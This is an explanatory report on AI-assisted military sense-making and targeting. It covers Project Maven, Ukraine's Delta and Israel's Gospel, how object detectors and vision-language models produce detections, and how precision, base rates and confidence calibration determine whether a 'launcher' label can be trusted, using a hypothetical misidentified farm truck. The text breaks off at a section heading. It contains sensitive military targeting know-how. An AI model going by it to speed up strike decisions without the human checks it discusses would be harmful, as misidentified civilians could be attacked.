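# Automated Sense-Making for Military Situational Awareness: Scene Recognition, Correlated Intelligence and Acting on Them Quickly

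## What automated sense-making is and where armed forces use it

Automated sense-making is the use of software to turn scattered observations into an account of a situation, and to revise that account as new evidence arrives. Armed forces apply it to drone video, satellite images, radar tracks, intercepted communications and written reports. The software picks out objects of interest, links reports that seem to concern the same thing, maps the result and, in some systems, proposes a response. A person then decides what to do. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credited one such system with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the war with Iran (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

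### Situational awareness and sense-making

Situational awareness is a term from aviation. Mica Endsley, an American engineer who studied pilots, gave it its standard definition in 1995, with three levels. A person first perceives what is present, then understands what it means, then anticipates what will happen next. For example, a pilot sees a second aircraft on the radar, recognises that it is turning to attack, and expects it to be in range in two minutes. Each level depends on the one before, so a pilot who never noticed the aircraft cannot anticipate what it will do. Endsley defined situational awareness as a person's state of knowledge at a given moment, which researchers can test by freezing a simulation and asking the pilot what is where.

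Sense-making is the process of reaching that state. The organisational psychologist Karl Weick described it in the 1990s as largely retrospective. People act, look at what has happened, and settle on an account plausible enough to keep going. His best-known case is the Mann Gulch forest fire of 1949, which killed thirteen firefighters. The crew expected to have the fire under control by ten the next morning, and they kept interpreting what they saw to fit that expectation until the fire was almost on them.

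Gary Klein, a psychologist who studied fire commanders and military officers, worked with several colleagues in the 2000s to explain how people make sense of a situation. People start from a frame, a provisional story about what is going on, and use it to decide which data matter. New data may add detail to the frame or fail to fit it. If the data don't fit, people either explain the mismatch away or look for another frame. Explaining it away is sometimes correct, because sensors do malfunction, but sometimes it keeps people from correcting a mistaken frame.

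The difference matters once software does part of the job. A screen can show a commander a full picture that looks current and feels like situational awareness, even though nobody has considered other explanations for the same reports.

### One sighting, from sensor to decision

A hypothetical case shows where automated sense-making can go wrong. At 06:10, a drone films a long truck beside a barn, some way behind the front. The truck belongs to a farm and carries irrigation pipes.

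Height, angle and weather limit what the drone's camera records, and the position it records may be some metres off. It films one side of the truck for forty seconds in low sun. No camera films the farmer unloading pipes at 06:30. This is a collection error, and no later step can recover the missing information.

Next, a computer-vision model (software trained on labelled images) draws a box around the truck and labels it "missile launcher" with a score of 0.87. This output is called a detection, and here the model has misclassified the truck. It could also have reported an object where there was none, or missed a real launcher under a net. The score of 0.87 does not necessarily mean there is an 87 percent chance that a launcher is there.

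The software then searches a database for anything nearby. It finds a radio intercept from 400 metres away, a villager's report from the previous day of "a launcher by the barn", and a three-year-old entry that lists the barn as an army depot. It links all three to the truck. The radio may belong to somebody else, which would make the link a false association. The villager may have mistaken the same farm truck for a launcher, in which case the software would count one mistake twice. The army may have left the barn long ago, which would make the entry a stale record, the kind of fault at issue in the 2026 US strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

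The map shows all this as one red symbol. The score, the age of the depot entry and the possibility that two reports share one cause are hidden unless someone clicks through to them. The symbol looks as reliable as the one next to it, which might be based on a week of continuous video.

The system then recommends options, such as an aircraft twelve minutes away or an artillery battery already in range. In public demonstrations of the American system, users compare such options by time to strike, distance and fuel, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a 2026 explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). None of these measures helps establish whether the truck is a launcher, so the ranking can be sound even if the truck has been misidentified. A list of options also draws attention to which weapon to use and away from whether to use one.

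The commander has perhaps ten minutes before the truck drives off. The commander needs positive identification, which means reasonable certainty that the truck is a lawful target, and a detection alone doesn't provide that. The commander can err by trusting a screen that looks conclusive, but would also have erred by distrusting it if the truck really had been a launcher. In Klein's terms, the detection established the frame "launcher", and every later step added detail to that frame without testing it.

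### Decision support systems and autonomous weapons

Software that covers most of this chain is called an AI decision support system (AI-DSS). In *Beyond Targeting*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) found no single clear definition in the literature. They define an AI-DSS as a system that performs six functions.

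| Function | What the software does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ingest | Takes in and connects many kinds of data in near real time | Imagery, sensor reports, unit positions, weather, social media |
| Generate | Produces information to suit one user's role | For an air defender, a list of airborne threats and the units able to intercept them |
| Enable | Lets users build their own displays and workflows | A duty officer sets up a screen for one assigned task |
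| Automate | Carries out steps that follow a decision | After a person approves, target data and fire orders go to an artillery unit |
| Share | Gives other authorised users all or part of the picture | A filtered version for an ally or for a unit with a poor connection |
| Interface | Exchanges data directly with older systems | A link to the software that directs US Army and Marine artillery |

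Only the first two or three of these are sense-making as psychologists use the term. "Automate" and "interface" include carrying out the decision, so an AI-DSS does much more than display information.

An AI decision-support system (AI-DSS) differs from an autonomous weapon in that a person approves the strike. Admiral Brad Cooper promised on X in March 2026 that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that the Patriot and Aegis air defences of the 1980s could already fire on incoming missiles automatically once operators switched that mode on.

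The line between a decision support system and an autonomous weapon depends much more on who decides than on the technology, since the same detection model could feed either. Requiring a person's approval also guarantees very little about what that person has checked.

### Maven, Delta and Gospel

The most widely documented of these systems is the American Project Maven. In 2017 the deputy secretary of defense, Bob Work, set up a team under a Marine intelligence officer, Colonel Drew Cukor, to bring AI into military operations. The team first worked on drone video that nobody had time to watch. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, a data-analysis company, has been the main industry partner since.

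"Maven" is the name of the whole programme, including its models for recognising objects. The Maven Smart System is the platform that people use. It takes in those models' detections along with many other feeds, including ground radar, radar images from aircraft and satellites, signals intelligence and documents. CSIS reports that the version at Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and that industry sources say the number has since grown significantly. Potential targets appear on the user's screen in yellow boxes, and from the same screen the user can choose a weapon, order the strike and watch the result.

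The Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which deploys at short notice to crises abroad, first tried the system in August 2020. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that the test did not go especially well, but by 2022 the system was central to the corps's targeting. It had about 20,000 users in May 2025. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official quoted by Harper, put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 that September. He linked the increase to the war with Iran. Every US combatant command had licences by early 2026. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports the Pentagon AI chief's estimate that the platform has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems for analysing data.

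NATO and Ukraine also use Maven. Ukraine relies on it, among other things, to help intercept Russian attack drones, according to Defence24's *Polish Armed Forces and artificial intelligence. MoD signs an agreement with Palantir*. Poland bought it on 27 November 2026. Defence24's *Poland turns to Palantir* reports that the deal runs for five years and is worth roughly $300 million, and that the defence minister said only Polish forces will hold the servers, data and encryption keys. The Dutch army wants a European alternative to the American system by 2028, according to Fakti.bg's *Poland signs $300 million deal with Palantir*, and Poland is developing two systems that could eventually replace Palantir's.

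Ukraine's own system, Delta, grew out of the work of Aerorozvidka, a volunteer group of drone operators and programmers, and the government formally adopted it in 2023. It is mainly a shared map that shows units and headquarters enemy positions drawn from drones, satellites, sensors and human reports. Israel's Gospel has a narrower job. It mainly recommends targets, mostly buildings, which an analyst then reviews (another Israeli system, Lavender, marks people). Maven provides both a shared picture and recommendations, along with the means to act on them.

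### Which language models Maven now uses

Computer vision gives Maven perception, the first of Endsley's levels. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, move it towards the other two. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven, has said they help analysts interpret an adversary's intent, develop courses of action and find patterns across thousands of detections. The choice of model for this work therefore matters, and the model changed in 2026.

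The model was originally Anthropic's Claude. During contract talks, Anthropic refused to drop its limits on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk and began replacing it. By October the department had stopped using all Anthropic products, as a spokesperson confirmed in MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, listed the replacements that month. Stan (2026) reports in *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* that the department now uses models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with models with public weights, such as Nvidia's Nemotron, and that application developers choose among them.

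It is less clear when Maven itself switched. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, as saying in September that Maven had moved over "months ago". *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*, from the Polish broadcaster TVN24, relays the account of BBC sources, who described Claude as part of Maven and said the Pentagon was still using Claude the week before the department confirmed the end of its use, including in support of operations against Iran. The sources gave no separate date for Claude's removal from Maven, so both accounts could be true.

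Michael said that Maven's users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than either. Sankar said the change had no operational impact. Neither compared how often the old and new models are right. A new model will probably make different mistakes, which users will have to learn to recognize.

### The case for these systems, and the 20-against-2,000 claim

People build and buy these systems because armies collect far more data than they can review. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, some drones filmed around the clock and nobody reviewed the footage. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of the company's images. Cukor recalls that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it.

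Combining records can also reveal facts that no single record shows. The online publication Lawfare reports that after Palantir's software reached US forces in Afghanistan in 2011, it emerged that they had raided one location at least 20 times.

The best-known figure for the gain comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024). It reports that, with Maven, about 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps's targeting cell matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq invasion's time-critical targeting cell, which was supported by more than 2,000 staff. Probasco based the comparison on Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises that begin in simulation and end with live fire at practice targets. The 2026 brief states the comparison more firmly, saying that 20 "warfighters" in 2022 did targeting work that had once required 2,000. CSIS attributes the same figure to exercises in 2023 and 2024.

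The comparison measured headcount at equal performance, but Probasco does not define equal performance, cite a source for the claim or give an error rate for either side. The settings also differ, because the 2003 cell worked in a live war, whereas practice targets have no civilians living next to them. The cell's air commander had almost 2,000 aircraft, according to the U.S. Air Force's *cfacc provides guidance for coalition air campaign*. The U.S. Air Force's *Time-sensitive targeting adds combat flexibility* describes how one B-1 bomber, on its way home from a planned mission, got orders to hit a leadership target elsewhere in Iraq and then turned back again to help ground troops under attack.

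Some of the labour may also have shifted to company engineers, whom the figure of 20 does not include. At least 21 companies, and perhaps as many as 70, worked on the system, and some of their engineers sat beside the soldiers during exercises. Probasco writes that the 2003 cell "benefitted from" its staff, which leaves unclear whether the 2,000 includes similar support staff.

A large saving is still plausible. Stanley has described people moving detections by hand between eight or nine systems, and software is good at eliminating that kind of work. But the comparison is evidence about staffing and speed, not about whether the 20 picked the right targets as often as the 2,000 did.

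Sankar's newer claim has the same gap. He says that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks and takes one person four hours with AI. Assuming eight-hour working days, that is a drop from about 4,000 hours of labour to four. The figure comes from the company that sells the software. Army leaders hope for 1,000 decisions an hour, including decisions to reject a target. If 20 people shared those evenly, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

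### What analysts find difficult

*Improving Sense-Making with Artificial Intelligence* (Warren, Menthe and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study for the US Air Force and Space Force, tells commanders to respect analysts' "tool fatigue", their weariness at having to keep learning new software. It advises the services to be selective and favour tools that fit the way analysts already work, partly because these need less training. Training is already under strain with Maven, which is spreading so fast that instructors are hurrying to put together a standard eight-hour course for operators, according to *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training* (U.S. Army).

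Data are another difficulty. Warren and colleagues want carefully built datasets with labels that properly describe their content, but Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found that much of the data in Army units sits in slides and home-made spreadsheets. The Army's supply reports also have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate. Software that ingests such reports will spread their errors faster and to more people.

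RAND also warns that analysts may lose their skills as software takes over their work, and recommends that they learn the limits of a system's training data so that they can anticipate its failures. Soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps noticed that a recognition algorithm was getting worse as the weather changed, and worked with the developers to improve it. At other times, Probasco reports, operators switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy fall. Noticing such a drop presumably takes the skill to read the images without the algorithm.

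## Scene recognition: what a detection in an image establishes

A detector, a type of computer-vision model, labeled the farm truck a "missile launcher". How far the label can be trusted depends on how often the detector makes this mistake and on how many real launchers there are to find.

### How a detector turns pixels into a box

The detector receives an image as a grid of numbers. A colour photograph has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue. A thermal image has one, for heat, and a radar image records how strongly each patch of ground reflected the signal.

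The detector is usually a neural network, a long chain of simple calculations with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Early steps respond to edges and changes in brightness. Later ones respond to combinations of these, such as a row of wheels or a long cylinder. The network learns these patterns from examples. Annotators draw a box around every object in thousands of images and name each one. The network predicts the boxes and names, and the training software adjusts the weights to bring its predictions closer to the annotators' answers. Training a single algorithm might take 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's 2026 book on Project Maven.

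Designs differ, but a typical detector then handles each new image like this:

1. It proposes a large number of candidate boxes, at different places and in different sizes.
2. For each box, it computes a score for every class on a fixed list, such as "truck", "tank" and "missile launcher".
3. It drops every box whose best score falls below a threshold that the developers or users have set.
4. Where several boxes overlap on one object, it keeps the box with the highest score.

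The boxes that remain are the detections. The demonstration that helped win approval for Project Maven in 2017 did even less. According to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a startup charged $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone video, and the model put a white dot on the screen whenever a certain object appeared.

The detector chooses from a fixed list of classes, so if the list has no class for trucks that carry pipes, it cannot label the farm truck correctly. It can only pick the nearest class it has, or give every class a score too low to pass the threshold. If the annotators labelled hundreds of launchers and never saw an irrigation truck, the detector will probably score a long vehicle with tubes on its back highest as a launcher.

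People choose the detection threshold. Lowering it puts more of the real launchers on the map, but also more farm trucks mistaken for launchers.

The detector may label the truck a launcher in all of the roughly 1,200 frames of a forty-second video. Those detections are closer to one observation than to 1,200, because the frames show the same side of the truck in the same low sun.

### How a vision-language model describes a scene

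A vision-language model produces sentences instead of bounding boxes. One part of it cuts the image into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A language model then uses these numbers and the user's question to write an answer piece by piece. The vision-language model learns which visual patterns go with which words by training on huge collections of captioned pictures.

*DroneGround* (2026), a paper on working out what a drone is carrying, points out that vision-language models interpret images through language and so can reason beyond predefined categories. An analyst can therefore ask about something that no developer anticipated, such as whether anyone is unloading a truck.

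A good description of the farm scene might be "a long truck with parallel tubes on its back, next to a barn and ploughed fields". It would serve an analyst better than the detector's label because it mentions the tubes without saying what they are. A bad description might be "a missile launcher preparing to fire", which adds an intention that an image can't show. A description like that makes several claims at once, usually with no separate score for each. The reader can't easily tell which parts came from the image and which came from typical captions of similar pictures.

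In Maven, the language models seem to work mostly downstream of the detectors. In the podcast discussion *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says that language models speed up the steps towards a decision but don't find the targets through computer vision. CSIS describes a Palantir example in which detections from an outside AI system enter the platform and an assistant answers questions about them in ordinary language. An assistant that receives only the list of detections has the label "launcher" but not the image of the launch tubes.

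### Something, a truck, a military truck, a lawful target

A red symbol on a map can stand for four different claims: that there is something beside a barn, that it is a truck, that it is a military truck, and that armed forces may lawfully attack it. Each claim after the first requires additional evidence.

An object can be detected in an image if it stands out from the ground around it, but telling what it is takes more detail. In 1958 John Johnson, who worked on night vision for the US Army, measured how much detail human observers needed to succeed half the time. They needed the equivalent of about two pixels across an object's narrower side to notice it, about eight to tell a truck from a tank, and about thirteen to tell one model from another. A pixel in a sharp commercial satellite image covers roughly 30 centimetres, so a truck 2.5 metres wide spans about eight. By Johnson's measure,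 which is only a rough guide for today's software, that is just about enough to recognise the object as a truck.

At any resolution, an image may not show whether a truck is military, because armies use civilian trucks and farmers buy old army ones. How much a detection establishes depends on the object. Hardly anyone but an army drives a tank, so a detected tank is almost certainly military. Detecting a truck establishes very little about whether it is military, and detecting a person establishes even less about whether they are a fighter. In many places, even carrying a rifle doesn't mean that someone is a fighter.

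Whether an object is legally a military objective depends mostly on facts outside the image. Under the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, an object qualifies if it contributes effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The United States has not ratified the protocol but applies a very similar definition. A missile launcher normally meets the test by its nature, while a barn can meet it only through its location, purpose or use. The barn's use can change in an afternoon, and its purpose means what somebody intends to do with it.

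Correctly identifying something as military may not be enough to establish that attacking it is lawful. A military ambulance is a military truck, and a wounded soldier who has stopped fighting is still in uniform, but attacking either is normally unlawful. Even if the truck were a launcher, the attacker would have to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage, and the image cannot show whether the farmer's family is in the barn.

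Imagery is often more useful for ruling out an attack than for justifying one. A red cross on a roof or children in a yard can be enough to stop a strike, but no single image is enough to justify one, except perhaps an image of a weapon in plain view, far from anyone else.

American doctrine similarly separates the machine's finding from the commander's judgement. Whitworth (2025), in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, spoke as director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which took over Maven's imagery work. He called positive identification the prerogative of the president, the defense secretary and the commanders to whom they delegate the power to engage. He described the agency's task as setting standards that uphold it.

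US forces made a related distinction between targets and "points of interest" in 2022, when they used Maven to find Russian equipment for Ukraine. They passed on only points of interest, which Manson describes as anything just short of the legal definition of a target. A package often gave a time, an elevation and a slightly imprecise position, and on the busiest day the Americans sent 267 of them, according to Kraus. The wording was political, because Washington did not want to appear to be fighting Russia itself, and a package could still lead to a strike within seconds.

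### Precision, recall and the base rate

Three measures describe how often a detector errs. Precision is the share of its reports that are correct. Recall is the share of the objects it is meant to find that it reports. The false-positive rate is the share of other objects that it reports by mistake.

A detection system can raise mostly false alarms and still find things that people miss, so one measure is not enough to judge it. In Maven's first deployment, in Somalia in 2017, Kraus reports that more than half of the detections were wrong, which means precision was below 50 percent. Special operators at first found the software useless and disconnected it. Yet during a live raid, the algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had noticed.

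Suppose that a detector examines 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are missile launchers. With a recall of 90 percent, it reports 90 of the launchers. With a false-positive rate of 1 percent, it also reports 99 of the 9,900 other vehicles as launchers. Of its 189 reports, 90 are right, so its precision is about 48 percent. Without other evidence, a commander who sees a box marked "launcher" should consider it slightly more likely to be wrong than right.

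In general,

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate)),

where the base rate is the share of launchers among all the vehicles, here 1 percent. The same detector performs very differently as that share changes:

| Launchers among 10,000 vehicles | Launchers reported | Other vehicles reported | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | about 100 | 8% |
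| 100 | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 90 | 91% |
| 5,000 | 4,500 | 50 | 99% |

The bottom row resembles a test range where half the vehicles are launchers. A detector with 99 percent precision there can have 8 percent in countryside full of farm traffic, so a precision figure means little without the mix of objects it was measured on.

Accuracy, the term that officials and journalists use most, can mislead even more. The detector in the example classifies 9,891 of the 10,000 vehicles correctly, which is an accuracy of 98.9 percent, but a program that never reported anything would score 99 percent.

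To reach 90 percent precision with 100 launchers and the same recall, the developers would have to cut the false-positive rate to about 0.1 percent, a tenth of what it was. They could also raise the threshold. If that lowered recall to 70 percent and the false-positive rate to 0.2 percent, the system would report 70 launchers and about 20 other vehicles. Precision would rise to 78 percent, but the map would be missing 30 launchers instead of 10.

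Missed launchers are harder to deal with than false alarms. An analyst can in principle remove all 99 false alarms by checking every box, but to find the launchers that were never boxed, someone has to search the rest of the image.

The false alarms are also unevenly distributed. Suppose that 200 of the 9,900 other vehicles are long trucks loaded with pipes or logs, and that these account for 80 of the 99 false reports. Their drivers then face a 40 percent chance of appearing on the map as a launcher, compared with about 0.2 percent for everyone else. The average of 1 percent therefore greatly understates the danger to the drivers of these trucks.

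In real searches, a detector can also mistake a shadow or a barn roof for a vehicle. Testers therefore often count false alarms per image or per square kilometre, and the total grows with the area searched. Whitworth said that NGA gets millions of detections a day. At 99 percent precision, one million detections a day would still include 10,000 wrong ones.

Manson has heard an argument about a possible war at sea with China that also depends on the base rate. According to this argument, once fighting starts and civilian ships have had time to leave an area, almost everything left there is hostile. An algorithm would then be good enough if it could detect that a ship was there, even if it couldn't identify the ship or sometimes lost track of it. The arithmetic is sound, but calling the remaining ships hostile assumes that the civilians have left, and the detector doesn't test that assumption.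 A fishing boat that missed the warning would look like any other object in the area.

### What officials have published about Maven's accuracy

The best-known figures for Maven come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. Military Times, relaying those figures, reports that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps, and that Maven's rate fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility.

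These numbers are hard to interpret because Military Times doesn't say which objects the testers used or what they counted as correct. If 60 percent is the share of real objects that Maven found and named, it is recall, which doesn't count false alarms. In the worked example, Maven would then correctly report 60 launchers and wrongly report the same 99 other vehicles as launchers, a precision of 38 percent. If 60 percent is the share of Maven's reports that were right, it is precision, which would change with the mix of objects in the test.

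The analysts were wrong 16 percent of the time, so a human check does not guarantee a correct result. A machine that is right 60 percent of the time may still be worth having for footage that nobody would otherwise watch, provided that somebody checks what it finds.

These figures are now out of date, because developers have retrained the models and recognition software in general has improved a great deal. Officials' more recent statements are mostly about speed. In his 2025 speech, Whitworth said that everyone wants a report card, and that nothing in targeting is more vital than distinguishing combatants from non-combatants. He then proposed to measure the year by how quickly the models produce their results, and reported that their delay had improved by 80 percent. That improvement is useful to a commander with ten minutes, but running five times faster does not make a detector less likely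 to mistake pipes for missiles.

NGA says on its public page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* that Maven has already helped military commands with objectives that include improving the models' accuracy "to meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance". On the 2024 figures, matching human performance would mean closing a gap of 24 points. The page gives no accuracy rate and describes no test, so it is unclear whether the models have reached human performance or are only moving towards it.

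NGA has also begun to accredit models. Developers submit a model for review against the agency's standards, which include criteria for a "model card", a document that typically sets out what a model is for and how well it works. By May 2025 the agency had accredited two models, one of which was in use in Maven, according to Whitworth. SpaceWatch.Global's *GEOINT 2026* (2026) reports that a further campaign for computer-vision models ran until 21 July 2026. It also reports that NGA's deputy director, Brett Markham, said the agency lacks the time and expertise to build frontier models from scratch and wants industry to supply them. That makes independent testing more important, because the companies selling the models will also know them best.

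A table of error rates by terrain and weather would show an adversary where to hide, which is a good reason to keep it secret from outsiders. That is no reason to withhold it from users, because a commander needs it to judge whether a detection made in today's fog is as trustworthy as one made yesterday.

### Why accuracy falls in new conditions

A detector learns whatever patterns separate the labelled objects from the background in its training images. Some of those patterns belong to the object, and others are incidental, resulting from where and when the images were taken. As long as new images resemble the training images, the detector's results don't show which kind of pattern it relies on.

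A detection model's success rate can fall when the terrain changes. *Point, click, destroy* reports that models that succeeded 70 percent of the time in Afghanistan fell to 30 percent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of thick green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. The models had probably learned to pick out a dark shape on a pale surface, which works well in a desert.

In Ukraine, detectors also had to handle snow and tanks whose turrets had been blown off. Snow hides edges and changes the contrast between a vehicle and the ground. A missing turret removes one of a tank's most distinctive features. If a detector does recognise a damaged tank, it will correctly label it "tank", even though there is no longer any point in attacking it.

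Retraining can repair much of this. Manson says the American team supporting Ukraine in early 2022 gathered more satellite images and got companies to retrain the algorithms overnight, using the long column of Russian vehicles heading for Kyiv. According to Whitworth, NGA has since developed a system that lets troops in the field train a model for a specific need within hours or days instead of months. Both remedies need new images with correct labels, and somebody has to notice the problem first. A model retrained on a column of tanks on a winter road may need retraining again when the tanks leave the road and the snow melts.

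Changing the sensor can disrupt recognition as much as changing the country. A satellite directly above a truck sees its roof, while a low-flying drone sees its side. In radar images, metal corners look bright and there is no colour. The Pentagon ran into difficulties of this kind when it tried to adapt Maven's algorithms, which had worked on satellite imagery among other things, to run on board drones in the Pacific. Developers fed them a large amount of data on Chinese vessels, and a demonstration for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in the summer of 2025 showed that they could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer. Manson concludes that automatic target recognition has not been successful on these drones. She partly blames late deliveries, bureaucratic infighting and the difficulty of fitting software to many kinds of drone, so poor recognition by the algorithms doesn't explain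 the whole failure.

Poor conditions can lower recall and raise the false-positive rate at the same time. Suppose that fog lowers the example detector's recall from 90 to 60 percent and raises its false-positive rate from 1 to 3 percent. It now correctly detects 60 launchers and mislabels 297 other vehicles as launchers. Precision drops from 48 to 17 percent, but the boxes on the screen look the same. The confidence scores may not show the drop either. An experimental Air Force model was right about 25 percent of the time when its confidence score was 90 percent.

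Camouflage mainly lowers recall. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. He thinks it works well in large offensives, where vehicles move in the open. His figure is an estimate, not a test result, but he builds semi-autonomous drones and so has little reason to understate what they can do.

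Decoys lower a detector's precision. If 100 convincing dummy launchers joined the 10,000 vehicles, and the detector reported them at the same rate as real ones, it would add 90 false reports to the existing 99. Precision would fall from 48 to 32 percent. In one sense these reports would not be a new kind of mistake, because the dummies do look like launchers. More images of the same kind would show the same resemblance, so they would not help distinguish the dummies from real launchers.

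An army camouflages whatever it most wants to protect and places decoys where it wants the other side to look, whereas fog obscures tanks and tractors alike. A detector that did well on last month's images may therefore do worst on the objects that matter most this month, and a test on images from an exercise will tend to overstate its accuracy.

### How vision-language models do on simple and overhead images

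Vision-language models are trained on far more varied images than specialised detectors, which might help them with unfamiliar terrain. But tests from late 2026 suggest that visual perception is still the weak point of even the best general-purpose models.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers grouped the questions into families of four close variants and ran each question repeatedly. The five best models got 96 to 98 percent right on a single try. When a family counted only if the model answered every variant correctly every time, their average fell to 85.8 percent. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped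 much less with visual perception than with text.

The 73 percent is a share of the models' errors, not of all the images they were shown. The researchers built the question families from prompts that at least one model had already failed, which makes the exam harder than a random sample of easy pictures. Its images show everyday scenes, not drone footage. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also found consistent weaknesses, using a larger set of 2,876 visual questions that ordinary people can reliably solve, in seven categories from reading text to tracking objects.

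Counting is the skill that carries over most directly to military use. CSIS writes that software can largely automate tasks such as counting the vehicles or people in an image. That may well be true of a detector trained for the task on clear pictures, but it is less safe to assume of a general model asked in plain language how many of the trucks by the barn have their engines running. That question has much the same structure as the one about the mugs.

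*EarthRecord* (2026) is a closer comparison for images from above, although its subject is civilian. It tests 12 models on how land has changed across four decades of satellite imagery. Some questions can be answered from recorded variables, while others require the model to map the change from the imagery. Each model answered every question three times. The six leading models were right on some runs and wrong on others for 13.7 percent of the mapping questions, compared with 4.6 percent of those they could compute from the record. When a question counted only if all three runs were right, their scores fell by 6.8 points on mapping and by 2.4 points on the recorded variables. Slow changes in land differ from a truck in a single frame, but the gap fits the pattern in the other two tests. It also suggests that a language model in a system like Maven will be more consistent when it reasons about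 a list of detections than when it looks at the image, even if the list wrongly includes the farm truck.

A model can, however, be consistently wrong. Claude Opus 5.5, which did best, answered 193 of 226 questions correctly in all three runs, 13 in only some runs and 20 in none. An analyst who repeated each question and looked for disagreement could have caught the 13, but might well have missed most of the 20, since the three wrong answers could have been the same. GPT-6 Luna, the least consistent model, answered 100 of the 226 correctly in only some runs. Maven's application developers can choose among several companies' models, and differences this large mean their choice affects accuracy as well as speed.

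## Confidence scores and when they can be believed

Running a detector again on the same frame gives the same result, so a second run adds no information. The only indication of uncertainty is the confidence score beside the label, which was 0.87 for the farm truck.

### What a score of 0.87 should mean

A detector computes a raw number for each class, and a final formula squeezes these numbers into scores between 0 and 1. Nothing in that formula makes 0.87 a probability. The score deserves that name only if about 87 percent of the detections that receive it turn out to be right. A system is calibrated if this holds at every level:

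P(correct | score = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

Calibration measures how closely a detector's confidence scores match how often it is right, which is different from accuracy. A detector that is right 95 percent of the time but gives every detection a score of 0.70 is accurate but badly calibrated. If a detector is right only 30 percent of the time but scores every detection 0.30, it is perfectly calibrated, and a commander could at least allow for its error rate when planning.

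But calibration alone isn't worth much. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, a study of models for satellite and aerial images, point out that a program can be calibrated by always giving the base rate as its score. If 100 of 10,000 vehicles were launchers, it would give every vehicle a launcher score of 0.01. Those scores would be correct on average but wouldn't help anyone find a launcher.

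### Measuring calibration on 200 detections

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Testers sort detections into groups by score, compare the average score in each group with the share that was correct, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (n_b ÷ N) × |share correct in group b − average score in group b|,

where n_b is the number of detections in group b and N is the total. For a detector, the share correct is its precision, as *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) explains. Here are 200 invented detections:

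| Score | Detections | Average score | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.60 | 40 | 0.55 | 18 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| 0.60–0.70 | 30 | 0.65 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| 0.70–0.80 | 30 | 0.75 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| 0.80–0.90 | 40 | 0.85 | 26 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| 0.90–1.00 | 60 | 0.95 | 48 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

The weighted gaps add up to (4 + 4.5 + 4.5 + 8 + 9) ÷ 200, an ECE of 0.15. The average score exceeds the share correct in every row, so this detector is overconfident. If it had produced the farm truck's score of 0.87, a better estimate of the chance that the label was correct would be 65 percent.

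Even that estimate may be badly off for this particular truck. Suppose the 40 detections in the fourth row consist of 20 tanks, all labelled correctly, and 20 long trucks, of which six are launchers. The labels are then right for 100 percent of the tanks and 30 percent of the trucks. Lowering all 40 scores to 0.65 would close the gap in the table, but the score would be too low for the tanks and too high for the trucks.

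The result also depends on whether testers pool all detections or average over images. One image of a column of 60 easily recognised tanks can dominate a pooled figure but counts only once in an average over images. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026), on finding tiny people in infrared drone footage, shows mathematically that this choice changes the measured error, so two suppliers' ECE figures may not be comparable. The 2025 review reports that calibration is also generally worse at the edges of an image than in the middle.

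### The Air Force model that was right 25 percent of the time

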